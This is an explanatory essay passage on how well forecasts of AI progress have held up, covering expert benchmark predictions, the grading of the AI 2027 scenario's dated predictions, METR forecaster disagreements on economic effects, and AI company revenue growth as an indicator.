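Experts have often underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its current panel is still substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to expect the panel's 2050 forecast to move earlier, but it doesn't show by how much, because AI has improved faster on benchmarks than on other parts of the problem.

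Fast scenarios, by contrast, have predicted progress too early. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, fell well short, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, about six months later than in that scenario. Greenblatt's forecast for 2026, though, seems too slow, since it predicted a much smaller speed-up from AI than METR's central estimate for Anthropic implies.

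*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it contains many dated predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they had forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category, gave a mean of 75%. By July, new data had raised the 65% figure to about 75%, and in August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%.

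In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become about 50, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 80%, they would run from mid-2027 to about September 2028. Progress can therefore be about a third slower than forecast and delay these events by only a year or so, which makes little difference to a government that needs several years to prepare.

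Lifland and his co-authors now say that the acceleration caused by AI is five months ahead of the scenario. This can be true even though AI's abilities are behind it, if AI of a given ability helps researchers more than the scenario assumed. The evidence that abilities are behind is much stronger, because it comes from many separate predictions, while the claim that acceleration is ahead rests on one uncertain estimate for one company. Naam calculates that the original scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100.

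### From benchmarks to the economy

Even an accurate benchmark forecast would tell us little about how soon the economy will change. In METR's pilot study, forecasters also estimated the probability of extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The AI forecasters' median estimate was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The two groups still disagreed when they assumed that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast. The AI forecasters generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that general AI had arrived and would transform energy use. Superforecasters expected physical and technical barriers and human intervention to prevent most of the effects.

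Revenue reflects economic change more directly than test scores do, and Todd calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. By his figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This apparent acceleration may reflect Anthropic's rising share of the total, because Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

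Suppose one company earns $10 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. If Anthropic's growth slows to OpenAI's rate now that it has caught up, the apparent acceleration will disappear. If Anthropic keeps growing tenfold a year after it accounts for most of the total, the industry's revenue will have accelerated. That would be better evidence of economic change than a longer time horizon.
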